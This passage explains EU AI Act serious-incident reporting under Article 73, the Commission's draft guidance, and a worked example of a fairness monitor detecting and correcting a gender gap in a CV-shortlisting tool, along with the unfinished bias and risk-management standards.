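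### When a gap becomes a serious incident

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. These include incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination can therefore be a serious incident even if nobody suffers physical harm.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would narrow this to breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people who have names from a certain region or live in certain neighbourhoods. Another example is a model that systematically rejects loan applicants from mostly minority areas because it uses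 postcodes.

The words "large scale" do not appear in this part of the Act's definition. The Commission reasons that without this filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action, which is a fair concern given how many false alarms a monitor can produce. But the filter would probably exclude the case of Alexa, the invented PhD applicant, even if her low score resulted from unlawful discrimination. It could also exclude each small employer's case when the same fault affects hundreds of people across all of them. The vendor should therefore judge scale across all its customers.

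A monitor's warning doesn't by itself establish a breach, because a gap can have a lawful explanation. This makes the reporting deadline uncertain. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has 15 days at most, counted from the day when it, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. But the article doesn't define when someone becomes "aware" of discrimination. It might be the day of the warning, the day staff rule out innocent explanations, or the day a lawyer concludes that the gap is probably unlawful.

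The middle option seems the most sensible, because reporting every warning would overwhelm the authorities and waiting for legal certainty could take years. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so a provider can report before finishing its investigation.

The draft guidance defines a malfunction partly as a failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. A vendor that had promised a gap between groups below 5 points would find it hard to deny that a 12-point gap was a malfunction. It could dispute this more easily if it had promised nothing, though the draft also lists misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of malfunctions. The definition could therefore discourage vendors from stating how their systems perform for different groups.

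The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for this guidance. The Commission published the draft the following month, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### From a warning to a correction

Suppose a large employer uses a vendor's tool to shortlist applicants and compares the shortlisting rates of men and women every quarter. The employer doesn't need special permission to process data on sex. In one quarter, the tool shortlists 1,200 of 4,000 men (30%) and 360 of 2,000 women (18%). The gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, so even the lower end of the interval, 6.3 points, is above the employer's tolerance of 5 points.

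Staff first check for data errors and compare applicants for the same kinds of job, but the gap remains. They then read some of the rejected CVs and notice that many include a career break. When they remove the break from a sample of CVs and score them again, the scores rise sharply. The table shows how the case might continue, with invented dates for the employer's steps.

| Time | Who acts | What they do | Article |
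|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Employer | Receives the warning and starts to investigate | 26 |
| Day 5 | Employer | Identifies career breaks as the likely cause, informs the vendor and the authority of a risk, and suspends the tool | 26 |
| Day 12 | Employer | Concludes that large-scale discrimination is likely and informs the vendor, then the authority | 26 |
| Day 27 at the latest | Vendor | Reports a serious incident, if awareness dates from day 12 | 73 |
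| Within 7 days of receiving the report | Authority | Takes appropriate measures | 73 |
| After the report, without delay | Vendor | Investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the tool | 73 |

The employer needs only a reason to suspect an unacceptable risk, not proof of discrimination, to suspend the tool on day 5. If it later identifies a serious incident, it must inform the vendor "immediately", which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours, it counts as unreachable under the draft, and the employer must report the incident itself.

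An authority might decide that the employer was aware of the incident on day 5, which would make the vendor's deadline day 20. The employer should therefore keep a dated record of what it knew. A monitor can supply the measurements, but staff have to add their own findings to that record.

The deadline could be much shorter if other customers have the same problem. When one operator's unlawful practice harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time, it may be a "widespread infringement", which the provider must report within two days. Under the draft guidance, the case must also qualify as a serious incident. A vendor that receives counts from all its customers could quickly find out which deadline applies, but without them it might have to contact every customer first.

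Before informing the authorities, the vendor must not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, which may rule out retraining it at once. The draft guidance lists overwriting training data, changing log files and disabling monitoring tools as examples of such changes. The vendor should save a copy of the old model with its data and logs, and the employer should save the monitor's counts.

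If the vendor then changes the tool so that career breaks no longer lower the score, it should test the new version on the same CVs, check whether the gap has narrowed within each type of job, and look for new gaps between other groups. If the tool doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to tell its other customers where applicable. A change that the vendor hadn't planned for and that affects compliance could count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment before release.

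These articles are mainly about repairing the system. If the women were as well qualified as the men, the tool should have shortlisted about 240 more of them, but neither Article 20 nor Article 73 expressly requires the employer to reconsider their applications. The women may have claims under discrimination law, but they would first have to find out what happened. Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but not to publish the gap.

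When an authority receives a report of a serious incident involving fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality bodies. Article 77 lets these bodies obtain documentation created under the Act when they need it for their work. As adopted in 2024, the article also lets them ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system if the documents are not enough to establish a breach.

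Access to documents helps an equality body only if someone recorded the necessary data. In this case, it would need the numbers of men and women who applied and who succeeded, by type of job and by quarter. A test of the tool could show that it still marks down career breaks, but if the employer had deleted its applications and never kept counts, the test couldn't show how many women lost a place on a shortlist.

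### Standards and guidance that are still missing

Technical standards could settle some of what the Act leaves open. Systems that conform to a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, as the European Parliament notes. The quality management standard, the only one published by October 2026, may help a provider organise post-market monitoring, but it is unlikely to settle which gap between groups to measure.

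The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is the most relevant to fairness monitors. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it will define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in the design of algorithms. This includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer under their own specification of the system. DIN, the German standards body, lists an English draft dated November 2026 on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

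That reference to the organisation's own specification could be a weakness. If a lender specifies only unequal error rates as unwanted, it might pay little attention to a large difference in acceptance rates. The final standard may contain safeguards against this. Either way, a presumption of compliance with the AI Act would not protect the lender from a claim under discrimination law.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is also unfinished. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters completed a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, when outsiders can comment.

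To save time, the European standards bodies have decided that some AI standards can skip the usual final vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. If the bodies used this procedure for the bias standard, they could publish it with a serious flaw that an equality organisation had already pointed out. *Standardised bias*, a critique of the standards bodies' role under the Act, questions how far standardisation can deal with fundamental rights.

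The Commission is also preparing guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems, to supplement its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For fairness monitoring, the guidance on post-market monitoring plans may matter most. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a template in a binding legal measure. The amended Article 72 instead requires guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027.

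This leaves providers three months between the Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans and the start of their duties. That is enough to fill in a template, but not to agree on data with dozens of customers or collect enough decisions about a small group. Suppose a recruitment vendor's customers together have 900 applicants a month from group A and 100 from group B. With separate intervals, the vendor would need about 16 months to measure the parity gap to within 5 points. To have that figure when its duties begin in December 2027, it would have had to start counting in August 2026, about a year before the guidance is due.
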